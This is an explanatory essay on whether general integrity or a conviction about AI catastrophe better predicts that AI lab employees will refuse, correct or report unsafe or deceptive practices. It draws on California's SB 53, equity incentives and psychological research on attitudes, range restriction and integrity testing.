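# Is general integrity or specific safety conviction a better predictor of responsible conduct at AI labs?

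## What do integrity, safety conviction and responsible conduct mean at an AI lab?

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their employees often learn of a problem with a model before regulators or the public do, and some of them have to decide whether to go along when a manager wants to skip a test or give a misleading account of one. The employees most likely to refuse might be those who are honest and principled in everything they do, or those who believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Nobody has measured both traits in lab staff and then tracked how those people behaved, so the evidence has to come from research on other workplaces and from the public record of the labs.

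An invented case helps clarify the terms. A lab plans to release a new model in the morning. According to the launch document, outside experts tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon and found no serious concern. An engineer on the approval list knows that the experts had four days with an earlier version, and that her team finished about half of the planned tests on the final one. Her manager asks her to approve the document tonight and says the remaining tests will probably come out fine, which may well be true.

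In California that document could break the law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI legislation, contains the text of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. By the time such a model launches, a developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the risk or its handling of it. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but that exception would be hard to apply to a claim that the engineer knows to be wrong. The company pays the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation.

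### Why the choice is hard

Some lab employees think much more than a fine is at stake. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 staff including senior executives asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes their reasoning that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up development. They fear that systems will then improve faster than people can test or control them. California's legislators passed the act with AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in mind.

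The opposing consideration is money, much of it paid as equity, a stake in the company that replaces part of a salary. Equity comes either as shares or as options, which give the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that when Anthropic listed in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. The shares went on sale at $83, so a typical option was worth about $80. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's wealth at over $40 million, but a few hundred early hires pull that average up. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of roughly 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, which suggests that the median employee has closer to $10 million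 than to $40 million.

Companies usually hand over equity in instalments across several years, so an employee who leaves early or is fired loses the rest. A delayed launch can also lower the value of everyone's shares, including those of the employee's friends. These are examples of pressure, meaning any way that responsible conduct leaves a person worse off. Equity can also reduce this pressure. Someone who has already sold $10 million of stock can afford to lose a job, unlike most people who object at work.

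### General integrity

General integrity is a stable tendency to be honest, keep commitments and treat people fairly in all kinds of situations, even when this requires a sacrifice. Philosophers disagree about what integrity means, and the choice of meaning matters for this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* associates Bernard Williams with the view that integrity means holding to the commitments that give a person's life its character. On this view, someone who has built a life around preventing an AI catastrophe, and lies for that cause, may have integrity. Integrity then can't be compared with conviction, because acting on a strong conviction already counts as integrity. Critics of such views reply that we expect people of integrity to be honest with others and to behave well in matters that are not central to their lives, so a used-car salesman who is wholeheartedly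 devoted to selling cars, and lies to do it, does not qualify. Comparing integrity with conviction requires this more demanding sense, which includes honesty.

A definition of integrity also has to cover acting on one's values when that is hard. Miller's *Integrity* describes a version in which a person's behaviour must match their values under temptation or social pressure, and must come from those values. If the engineer refuses to approve the document only because she dislikes her manager, her refusal is useful to the public, but we learn very little about her integrity.

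Integrity is different from following rules. Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* separates two traits that people often treat as one. Honesty-Humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Conscientiousness covers order, hard work, attention to detail and caution. A highly conscientious engineer might check that every field in the launch document is complete, correct two typing errors and approve it on time. People who score high on Honesty-Humility do feel little temptation to break rules, but Lee and Ashton mean rule-breaking for personal profit. Telling a regulator about the missing tests might break a confidentiality rule without bringing any profit.

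Loyalty, a devotion to a person or group, is harder to separate from integrity, because integrity includes keeping commitments. The engineer promised to protect her employer's secrets, and her colleagues rely on her. A loyal employee may sign the document to protect the team. An employee with integrity feels the same pull but will not lie to outsiders for the team, although she may well hesitate before taking the matter outside the company. A person of integrity can also be wrong. If the engineer sincerely believes that half of the tests were enough, she may sign with a clear conscience.

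### Safety conviction

Safety conviction is a strongly held belief that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that preventing this is a moral duty. People can hold the factual part of this belief without the moral part, and vice versa. For example, an engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent but feels no more personal duty to act on that estimate than on a recession forecast lacks safety conviction.

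Psychologists call the moral half moral conviction, an attitude on a single issue that a person experiences as a matter of right and wrong. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* measured it by having people rate, on five-point scales, how far their position was connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong and how far it reflected their core moral beliefs. Separate questions covered how important the issue was to them and how certain they were. Separating these measures is useful at a lab because many people there presumably find AI risk important, and some are very sure of their opinions about it, without feeling any duty to act.

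A job on a safety team is poor evidence of conviction. People take such jobs because the research is interesting or the pay is good, and the job itself may wear down whatever conviction they brought. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues the second point: managers can order safety researchers to do work they never agreed to or be fired, and long hours among colleagues on the same pay are bad for anyone's judgement about safety. The essay reasons from how companies work and offers no measurements, but its argument is enough to rule out using a job title as a proxy for belief. Conviction also exists outside safety teams. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures on the July letter by early August, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Some people who fear AI argue for taking ordinary engineering jobs at the labs so that those jobs are held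 by people who are worried. The signatures show how far concern has spread, but they are weaker evidence of how much anyone would give up for it, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter within about a day.

Belonging to a movement is weak evidence of safety conviction too. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to do good. Members gain friends, job leads and a shared vocabulary, and they can enjoy all of these without much conviction. Membership may still help conviction last. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation from that movement, recommends that lab employees keep up contact with the wider safety community so that their values do not drift toward those of the people around them.

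### Four engineers

Both traits come in degrees, and most people presumably fall between the extremes. The extremes still help show where the traits would lead to different behaviour.

An engineer high in both integrity and safety conviction refuses to approve the document, explains what is wrong with it and keeps pressing until someone corrects it. She probably also wants the missing tests done before launch. An engineer low in both approves it, unless she thinks someone will find out. The law and the company's own checks have to keep her from acting irresponsibly.

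The engineer with high integrity and low conviction will not sign a false statement. She would object in the same way to an inflated sales figure. But if her manager corrects the passage to give the true number of tests and days, she no longer has an objection. She may then readily approve the launch of a half-tested model, because the document is accurate and she does not think the model is dangerous.

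An engineer with low integrity and high conviction is hard to predict, because her conviction determines what she wants to happen to the model but not whether she will be honest in pursuing it. She cares about the missing tests and may fight harder for them than anyone else. She may also approve the false statement, reasoning that her lab is more careful than its rivals and must stay ahead of them, or that she should save her influence for a more dangerous model next year. Or she may go to a journalist and make the results sound worse than they are.

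### Six kinds of conduct

Responsible conduct means refusing, correcting, reporting or disclosing unsafe or deceptive practices, and not taking part in them. That takes in several acts with very different costs, and a trait that predicts one of them need not predict the others. The engineer could do any of the following, or several in turn:

- She can avoid deceiving anyone herself, by declining to put her name to the false passage and leaving it at that. This is usually the cheapest course, and the document may go out anyway with someone else's approval.
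- She can object internally, to her manager or through a formal channel. Under the California act, large developers must give staff who work on the most serious risks a way to report anonymously, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report.
- She can refuse a task. Even after her manager corrects the document, she might decline to help launch a model that she considers half-tested.
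- She can resign.
- She can speak publicly, in the press or online. This reaches the most people and may break her confidentiality agreement. The press is not among the recipients that the act lists for protected reports.
- She can report to an authority. The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general or a federal authority if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

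Every definition of whistleblowing includes reporting to an authority. Researchers disagree about whether internal objections also count, so a study's findings depend on which acts its definition covers.

Honesty bears most directly on the engineer's own statements. Lee and Ashton's Honesty-Humility scale does not include willingness to speak up in groups, which they place under Extraversion. People who avoid arguments score high on a facet of Agreeableness. So an engineer could be scrupulously honest but too shy or accommodating to object. An engineer who goes to the authorities or the press also needs a reason to accept serious personal consequences, and conviction is one plausible source.

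Resigning and staying are both best judged by what the person did about the wrong she knew of. Resignation needs particular care because outsiders see it most easily. An engineer who resigns without a word leaves the false passage for somebody else to approve. She has avoided taking part, which counts for something, but she has corrected nothing and warned nobody. People also resign for better pay, or because they are tired. Staying is just as ambiguous. 80,000 Hours, describing the labs as of 2023, suggested that a good employee can become part of an organisation's "conscience", and that criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. It also advised people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure to avoid the labs altogether. An engineer who stays has acted responsibly if she gets the passage corrected, but not if she stays for the sake of her future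 influence and approves the document, whatever she later does with that influence.

### The two positions

The best case for integrity starts with the variety of wrongs a lab can commit. A company can mislead people about privacy, copyright, benchmark scores or harm to users. Someone who worries only about catastrophe may not care much about any of these, but an honest person has a reason to object to all of them. Integrity also doesn't depend on a theory about which company ought to win or which lie would help humanity in the long run, so a clever manager has a harder time arguing someone out of it. On the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, people can fail to treat their own views with integrity by "recanting them under pressure, selling them out for rewards or to avoid penalties". She also thinks integrity requires respect for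 the judgement of others, which is why she denies that fanatics have it. The encyclopedia's entry adds the fair caution that nobody has made clear what proper respect amounts to, and that an admirable person who refuses to back down can look a lot like a fanatic.

The case for conviction is that honesty does little good if a person sees nothing worth objecting to. To an engineer who thinks of the model as an ordinary product, four days of testing on an earlier version may look like a detail, and the passage like normal corporate optimism. An engineer who has thought for years about engineered pandemics will probably stop at that line, and she has a reason to accept a large personal loss over it. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) describes such attitudes as comparatively immune to the influence of authorities and peers, the people pressuring the engineer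 that evening. According to *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, they also resist cost-benefit analysis, which should help when she stands to lose this much, though it could equally help someone dismiss the reasons for being honest. There is some evidence that people will pay for their convictions. *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions in Predicting Attitudes* cites research in which people with strong moral convictions about Wal-Mart's business practices paid more for consumer goods, though that is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up several million dollars in stock.

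## What would show that one trait predicts better than the other?

Both cases are plausible, but a few well-known former lab employees can't settle the matter, since supporters of either case could name one who seems to prove it. A fair comparison would measure how closely each trait correlates with responsible conduct among all the staff who faced a similar choice, including those who signed the document and never made the news.

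### What a correlation looks like in people

Psychologists usually express such a link as a correlation, r, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things go together. If integrity and responsible conduct correlated at 0, an integrity score would not help predict who refuses to sign, and at 1 it would predict this perfectly. Values in between are hard to picture, so *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) suggests turning them into success rates. The rate is 50 percent plus half of r for high scorers and 50 percent minus half of r for low scorers.

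Suppose that 200 engineers face the choice about the launch document. Half of them score high on integrity, and half of the 200 refuse to sign. If r is .30, about 65 of the 100 high scorers refuse, compared with 35 of the 100 low scorers. High scorers are nearly twice as likely to refuse, though about 35 of them still sign. Only 9 percent of the variation in conduct (r squared) goes along with the trait, but a regulator would probably care a lot about the difference between 65 refusals and 35.

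The conversion assumes that about half of the people act and half don't. Thompson found that it badly distorts the size of an effect when success rates are far from 50 percent, and Preece showed that the gap between two groups depends on the overall success rate as well as on the correlation. This is a serious problem for public objection, which is rare. In a lab of 1,000 people where half score high on integrity and only ten ever object in public, the correlation is just .10 even if all ten are high scorers, because the other 490 high scorers kept quiet. For rare acts, comparing the two groups' rates as a ratio is better.

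### What the second trait adds

The two traits may also be correlated, perhaps because people who take moral duties seriously are more likely both to be honest and to worry about catastrophe. If so, one trait could appear to predict responsible conduct only because people who have it tend to have the other.

Suppose that of 400 staff, 160 are high in both integrity and conviction, 160 are low in both, 40 are high only in integrity, and 40 are high only in conviction. Suppose also that only integrity affects conduct, so 65 percent of the high-integrity staff refuse to sign and 35 percent of the rest do, whatever they think about AI. A researcher who measured only conviction would still find that 59 percent of the convinced refuse and 41 percent of the unconvinced do, a correlation of .18, and might well conclude that labs should hire people who worry about AI. But among people with the same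 level of integrity, the convinced and the unconvinced refuse at the same rate, so measuring conviction as well as integrity wouldn't improve the prediction.

The fair test is whether each trait improves predictions of conduct once the other is known, and both could. A researcher compares people with similar integrity scores to see whether those with stronger safety convictions act differently, then compares people with similar convictions to see whether those with higher integrity scores act differently.

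Conviction could also have opposite effects on different people, which an average would hide. Suppose it raises the share of honest staff who correct the false passage from 50 to 80 percent, because they now see why the missing tests matter. Among less honest staff, it lowers the share from 40 to 10 percent, because they want their lab to beat a more careless rival. If the two groups are equally large, 45 percent of staff correct the passage with or without conviction, so the average effect is zero even though many people acted differently. A study therefore has to test combinations of the traits as well as each trait separately.

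### Specific predictors for specific acts

For decades psychologists found that attitudes predicted behaviour surprisingly poorly. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) describes a 1937 study in which Corey measured attitudes toward cheating with a highly reliable scale and found a correlation of only .02 with an objective measure of behaviour. Wicker's 1969 review of 42 studies found that attitudes typically correlated with behaviour at about .15 and rarely above .30. Corey's result should worry anyone who plans to measure integrity by asking lab staff how they feel about lying.

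Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, argued that researchers had often compared attitudes and behaviour that did not match. An act involves an action, a target, a context and a time, and an attitude can be specific or vague about each. They reviewed the research and found strong links only where attitude and behaviour matched closely on at least the action and the target. For example, someone's feelings about attending church next Sunday are a much better guide to whether they will go than their feelings about religion, which are a poor guide.

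The best-known illustration is a survey about birth control. Davidson and Jaccard (1979), in *Variables that moderate the attitude-behavior relation*, questioned 244 married women three times over two years. The women's general attitude to contraception barely predicted whether they used the pill (a correlation of .08), but a more specific measure of attitude had a correlation of .57. If half the women used the pill and half scored high on the specific measure, a correlation of .57 would mean that almost four in five high scorers used it, compared with about one in five low scorers. Macmillan's *Predicting Behavior*, a textbook summary of the study, adds that attitudes toward the pill itself and toward taking it were both related to use.

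*Population psychology*, a study of 270 married women in the American Midwest, also found that attitudes predicted intentions less well the more the two differed in specificity. Armitage and Christian cite Kraus's pooled analysis of eight studies that deliberately varied how closely attitudes and behaviour matched in specificity. Specific attitudes again predicted specific behaviour significantly better than general attitudes did.

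This seems to favor safety conviction, which concerns a particular danger, although "advanced AI could cause catastrophe" is still a fairly general belief for predicting whether someone will refuse to sign a document tonight. Tormala and Rucker (2025) point out in *Attitudes* that people may be fond of Yosemite National Park and not visit it because of the long drive, traffic and crowds. Similarly, two engineers can be equally afraid of AI while one thinks that objecting is her duty and the other thinks that it would waste her influence. A questionnaire that measures only how dangerous they think AI is would give them the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask what they think of objecting to particular people, given what they could lose by it.

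Davidson and Jaccard also proposed that attitudes predict behaviour less well when a long time passes before the behaviour, or when a person must complete a series of steps first. Both conditions are likely at a lab. Someone who fills in a questionnaire when hired may not face a serious test for three years, and someone who wants to report to the attorney general may first have to find the right documents and a lawyer.

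### Broad predictors for broad conduct

Matching also applies to general attitudes. Tormala and Rucker describe a 1974 study in which Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitude to being religious and about 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals and donating money to religious institutions. The general attitude predicted any single behaviour poorly but predicted the total very well.

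Personnel psychologists have debated whether broad or narrow traits better predict job performance. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, recommended broad traits because job performance itself covers many kinds of behaviour. They attributed the supposed advantages of narrow traits mostly to statistical artefacts. Paunonen, Rothstein and Jackson (1999), in *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, favoured measures that each capture one narrow trait. Their objection is relevant to general integrity, which combines several things, including honesty and keeping promises. These can conflict when an employee has promised to keep a secret, and a single integrity score would hide that conflict.

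Some arithmetic shows why a weak link to every act can become a respectable link to the total. Each act has its own causes, such as a bad night's sleep or a sympathetic manager, and these partly cancel out when a researcher adds many acts together. Suppose there are k equally weighted acts, and any two of them correlate at c. The correlation between a trait and the total is then

r(total) = (sum of the trait's correlations with the separate acts) / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

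Suppose there are ten kinds of responsible conduct at a lab, two about catastrophic risk and eight about matters such as privacy and honest sales figures, and any two of them correlate at .10. Suppose also that integrity correlates at .15 with all ten, while conviction correlates at .30 with the two safety acts and at 0 with the rest. The denominator of the formula is √19, or about 4.36. Integrity's correlation with the total is 1.5 / 4.36, or about .34, and conviction's is 0.6 / 4.36, or about .14. Integrity therefore predicts conduct as a whole more than twice as well as conviction does, even though conviction predicts each safety act twice as well.

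The inputs are invented, but the same pattern should appear at AI labs if both bodies of research carry over to them. Safety conviction would better predict narrow safety acts, and general integrity would better predict the whole range of conduct. Which trait is better therefore depends on what it is meant to predict. A regulator worried about engineered pandemics might accept an employee who ignores privacy violations, but a court relying on the company's statements probably would not.

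The forecast is least clear for the launch document, because making a false statement about safety is both a lie and a safety failure, so integrity and conviction are both relevant. If someone refuses to help with the launch after the manager has corrected the document, the refusal points to conviction.

Neither trait is likely to predict much alone. Armitage and Christian report a pooled analysis of 185 studies of a theory in which behaviour depends on people's intentions and on how much control they think they have. Intentions depend on attitudes, perceived social pressure and that same sense of control. Together, these factors accounted for 27 percent of the variation in later behaviour, a correlation of about .52. An engineer with plenty of conviction may still sign off on a launch because she thinks it will go ahead whatever she does.

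### When everyone at the lab is convinced

A trait can be an important cause of good conduct and still not predict who behaves well at a company where everyone has it. Statisticians call this range restriction, in which a correlation shrinks because everyone studied scores alike on one of the measures.

To see how much it shrinks, let R be the correlation among all the people who might work at a lab, and S the standard deviation of their conviction scores, which is the usual measure of spread. Let s be the smaller standard deviation among the people the lab actually hires. The correlation inside the lab is then

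r = R(s/S) / √(1 − R² + R²(s/S)²)

Quantargo's *range.correction*, a help page for statistical software, gives the same formula rearranged to calculate R from r. If R is .30 and hiring halves the spread, the correlation falls to .15/√.9325, or about .155. With an even split on both measures, 65% of high scorers on one measure and 35% of low scorers would score high on the other before hiring, compared with roughly 58% and 42% afterward.

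*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows the effect in data on people who took both of the main American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores correlated at .66. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, whose scores were about half as spread out, the correlation was only .43. The formula predicts .41. A small error is unsurprising because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same amount of scatter all along the line.

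Suppose a lab hires only people who are already convinced that AI could be catastrophic, but its staff vary in integrity as much as anyone else. A survey there finds that objecting to unsafe launches has a correlation of .155 with conviction and .25 with integrity, so integrity looks like the better predictor. But conviction may be the reason this lab has more objectors than an ordinary software company would in its place. One extra point on the conviction scale makes as much difference as it does elsewhere, but the correlation is lower because the staff differ less in conviction. Integrity's correlation would shrink in the same way at a lab that managed to hire only honest people.

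Whether to correct for this range restriction depends on how the correlation will be used. Someone choosing among applicants needs the correlation for the whole applicant pool, which requires the correction. A board member trying to predict which current staff will speak up needs the smaller, uncorrected correlation. Comparing labs would help estimate the correlation for applicants, because some labs probably hire people with stronger safety convictions than others do, but labs also differ in how they treat people who object, which could distort the comparison.

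The assumption that conduct improves in a straight line with conviction could fail badly when objecting requires a large personal sacrifice. Tormala and Rucker describe research on American congressional elections in which voters rated candidates from 1 to 9. Moving from slightly against a candidate to slightly in favour made a large difference to whether people voted for them, but moving from slightly to extremely in favour made little. Tormala and Rucker suggest that an expensive purchase such as a car might work differently, with attitudes having almost no effect until they are extremely favourable. Giving up several million dollars of stock could well follow the same pattern as the car purchase. In that case, moderately convinced staff would behave much like unconvinced staff, and a correlation across the whole lab would understate the effect of extreme conviction.

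### The missing denominator

Most of what outsiders know about lab staff concerns people who objected, and this makes conviction look important almost regardless of the facts. Suppose that a lab has 1,000 employees, ten of whom object publicly to something the company did, and that seven of those ten are convinced AI could cause catastrophe. To judge whether conviction makes people object, we would also need to know how many of the other 990 are convinced.

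| Convinced staff at the lab | Convinced staff who object | Other staff who object | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 of 100 (7%) | 3 of 900 (0.33%) | 21 |
| 500 | 7 of 500 (1.4%) | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 2.3 |
| 700 | 7 of 700 (1%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | 1 |
| 900 | 7 of 900 (0.78%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 0.26 |

Suppose ten of a lab's 1,000 staff object, and seven of the ten are convinced about safety. A newspaper list of their names would not show whether conviction predicts objecting, because that also depends on how many of the whole staff are convinced. If 100 are, they object at 21 times the rate of the others. If 500 are, the ratio is 2.3, and at 700 both groups object at the same rate. If 900 are convinced, the unconvinced are almost four times as likely to object.

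Correlations would describe these situations poorly. A ratio of 21 corresponds to a correlation of only .20, and a ratio of 2.3 to one of .04. Rosenthal's conversion would turn the .20 into rates of 60 and 40 percent, whereas the rates being compared are 7 percent and a third of 1 percent.

The ratios also depend heavily on who counts as convinced. If one of the seven turns out not to have been, the 21 drops to 13.5 and the 2.3 to 1.5. The number of convinced staff also varies with the question asked. Perhaps 900 people would agree that AI risk is important, while only 100 feel a moral duty to prevent a catastrophe. A researcher who counts the staff by one of these standards and the objectors by the other can get almost any answer. Counting signatures on the July letter won't help, since they are weak evidence of conviction.

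The same table applies to integrity, where the missing number is even harder to find. Employees sometimes post their views on AI risk, but there is rarely a public record of their small acts of honesty.

### How to read a real case

Public cases can still be useful if the reader sorts them by rules fixed beforehand. Otherwise it is easy to call an objector principled when one likes the objection and fanatical when one doesn't. Five facts are worth recording about each person:

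- The stated ground is what the person said was wrong, preferably at the time. "The document is false" and "the model is dangerous" are different grounds, and a case can involve both. Explanations that people give years later deserve less weight, since by then they know how the story ended.
- The earlier record is what the person had said about AI risk, or done when honesty was costly, before the dispute began. Without this rule the reasoning goes in a circle: a reader infers conviction from the objection and then uses the conviction to explain it.
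- The price is what the person gave up or put at risk, as far as they could tell when they acted. Stock that someone stood to lose counts even if the company later let them keep it. A loss that they had no reason to expect says little about their courage.
- The channel is which of the six kinds of responsible conduct the person chose, such as resigning or going to an authority. A reader should not add these up as if they were equal.
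- The result is what changed: a corrected statement, a delayed launch, or nothing. It is worth recording separately from the conduct, because a brave objection can fail, and a timid one can succeed when a manager was already having doubts.

Anything the record doesn't settle should stay "unknown". If the engineer from the launch-document case resigned without giving a reason, a careful reader would enter the resignation, and perhaps a forfeited bonus, and mark the reason "unknown". The same rules apply to colleagues who knew about the missing tests and stayed silent. Their reasons will be unknown far more often, which is one more way the public record is skewed towards the people who spoke.

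Even a carefully sorted set of cases leaves other explanations open, such as wealth. If people who joined a lab early are both richer and more worried about catastrophe than later hires, they may object more because they can afford to, which will look like an effect of conviction. Outside job offers can mislead in a similar way. A famous researcher who objects can expect a new position within weeks, whereas an employee whose visa depends on the job may have to leave the country.

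Access to information matters even more, since people can't object to something they never hear about. Safety staff see the results of dangerous-capability tests, while finance staff see revenue figures. If safety conviction is more common on safety teams, employees with that conviction will raise more safety problems simply because they see more of them, so a fair comparison is between people who saw the same problem.

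Press attention affects which acts researchers can count. Reporters are more likely to cover a resignation over extinction risk than a correction to a benchmark score, and an employee who quickly gets a false figure fixed may leave no public trace. The public record therefore overrepresents acts of safety conviction and the most public forms of objection. It probably also omits many cases where objecting worked.

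### A study that would settle it

A researcher would need several labs to cooperate, ideally with different levels of worry about AI among their staff. The researcher would measure both traits when people join, before any dispute could change their answers or reputation. To measure conviction, the researcher would ask them how dangerous they think AI is, how strongly they feel a duty to act, and which specific acts they think that duty requires. The measure of integrity shouldn't rely only on how people describe themselves, so former colleagues would rate it too, and the researcher might add small tests in which honesty costs money.

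The two measures would have to be about equally reliable. Random error in a measure lowers its correlation with other variables. If only half of the variation in integrity scores reflects real differences between people, a true correlation of .30 appears as .30 × √.5, or about .21. A precise conviction scale could then predict conduct better than an imprecise integrity scale even if integrity mattered more.

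The researcher would then follow the staff for several years and log each incident in which some of them learned of an unsafe or deceptive practice, including false statements about privacy or revenue. The log would list everyone who knew and what each of them did, if anything, including quiet internal objections. People who don't know the trait scores would judge the conduct. The researcher would then compare how well integrity and conviction predict each kind of act, and the total, among people with similar wealth and job prospects who saw the same problem. The analysis would also test whether the effect of one trait depends on the other.

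Sample size is a serious obstacle. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .30 at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a researcher needs about 85 people. If range restriction reduces that correlation to .155, the researcher needs about 325. Showing that one trait predicts better than the other requires even more people, roughly 1,000 to 1,400 to distinguish a correlation of .30 from one of .20, depending on how strongly the two traits correlate. These figures assume that the conduct is fairly common. If only one employee in a hundred ever objects publicly, a study would need 10,000 employees to include about 100 objectors.

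Staged tests could supply more cases. A lab might ask hundreds of staff to approve a document that contains a planted false claim about testing, and randomly vary whether the deadline is tonight or next week, or whether a senior manager is pressing them to sign. Randomization would show the effect of pressure much more clearly than real incidents can. Staff would have to agree in advance to occasional tests, and some would then guess that they were being tested. A staged test also can't put $10 million of someone's stock at risk, so the researcher would still need real incidents to study choices where people have the most money at stake.

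An outside body would have to hold the scores, because a manager who could look them up could avoid hiring the applicants most likely to object.

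## How well does measured integrity predict honest behaviour at work?

Nobody has run such a study, but employers have tested job applicants for integrity for decades, originally to predict who would steal from them. Psychologists have since compared hundreds of thousands of test scores with what the test-takers did at work, or admitted to doing.

### Measuring integrity

Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about dishonesty. In *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, the psychologist Paul Sackett lists their usual topics, such as how common theft is, how harshly employers should punish it, how easy it would be and what might excuse it. An applicant might estimate how many employees steal, or decide whether a manager should fire someone for stealing a box of pens. On some tests, applicants are also asked to list what they have stolen.

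Personality-based tests hide their purpose. Their questions cover things like dependability, thrill-seeking, hostility and trouble with authority, and publishers use them to predict absence, drug use and violence as well as theft. A rarer type of test looks like a reasoning puzzle. In Sackett's example, the applicant has to explain why American cars became more reliable. One answer is that carmakers used to know less about reliability. A more cynical answer, which worries the employer, is that they used to build bad cars on purpose to sell spare parts.

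The Honesty-Humility scale comes from personality research. People rate how well statements describe them. One statement is that they would steal a million dollars if they knew they would never get caught. Others concern luxury goods, status and sincerity.

### What the commercial tests predict

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) pooled 665 correlations from 576,464 data points in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, which a journal published in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Their main outcome was counterproductive work behaviour, meaning acts that harm the employer or colleagues, from lateness to fraud.

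The most useful figures come from studies that tested job applicants and later got evidence of misconduct from someone other than the employee. In these studies, scores on overt tests correlated .39 with good behaviour, and scores on personality-based tests .29, after corrections for measurement error and range restriction. If half of all employees misbehaved, a correlation of .39 would mean that about 30 percent of high scorers did, compared with 70 percent of low scorers.

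For theft alone, the correlation for overt tests was only .13. These tests ask many questions about stealing, yet they predict absence and rule-breaking better than theft. This may be partly because employers rarely catch thieves, but Ones and colleagues suspect that the tests really measure broad conscientiousness. That would make the scores less relevant to AI labs, because conscientious employees are not necessarily honest.

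Integrity test scores had almost no relation to intelligence, which suggests that a lab that hires the cleverest engineers will still get the usual mix of honest and dishonest people. The tests also seemed to predict misconduct better in complex jobs, where the correlation was .68, than in simpler ones, where it was about .4. Ones and colleagues speculate that people in complex jobs get less supervision and so have more chances to misbehave. But the .68 comes from only 2,246 people and doesn't separate misconduct people admitted to from misconduct in company records.

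### The dispute over the numbers

Much of this evidence came from companies that sell the tests. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) therefore pooled only the 104 studies that met professional standards, with test publishers and independent researchers about equally represented. The correlation with misconduct was .32 after correction for measurement error in the outcome. The correlation with job performance was .27 in publishers' studies and .12 in the others.

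Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* (2012) that the new analysis by Van Iddekinge's team covered only part of the evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge's team replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30 percent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Harris, Jones and colleagues pointed out in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012) that even the new analysis found a meaningful link between integrity test scores and misconduct.

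Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to reconcile two meta-analyses but could not, because neither side had published enough detail for an outsider to recheck the data. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-estimated the correlation between integrity test scores and job performance at .44 from the older analysis and .18 from the newer one, each based on about 7,000 applicants. They averaged the two to .31, which is a sensible guess, but nobody knows why the two sets of studies differ. Job performance is also a poor measure of responsible conduct at a lab, because the manager who wanted the launch document approved would probably also write the engineer's performance review.

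The source of the misconduct data makes an even larger difference. In Van Iddekinge and colleagues' analysis, integrity scores correlated .42 with self-reported misconduct, but only .15 with employee records and .11 with reports by other people. Some people may try to look good on both the integrity test and the misconduct questionnaire, which would inflate the .42. Employers may also miss most misconduct. If half of a company's staff break the rules and the true correlation is .42, then 71 percent of low scorers and 29 percent of high scorers break them. If the company catches one offender in five, its records will show 14 percent of low scorers and 6 percent of high scorers, and the correlation will drop to .14. Missed offences alone could therefore produce a gap this large. Ones and colleagues also cite research on juvenile delinquency in which admissions correlated about .50 with actual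 behaviour, so admissions are informative but far from complete.

### Honesty-Humility at work

Honesty-Humility predicts counterproductive behaviour at work at least as well as the commercial tests do. *The Importance of Being Humble* (Lee, Berry and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2019) pooled the research and found a correlation of -.44 between the two, after correcting for measurement error in both. The scale improved predictions of misconduct even after accounting for integrity-test scores, intelligence and other personality traits.

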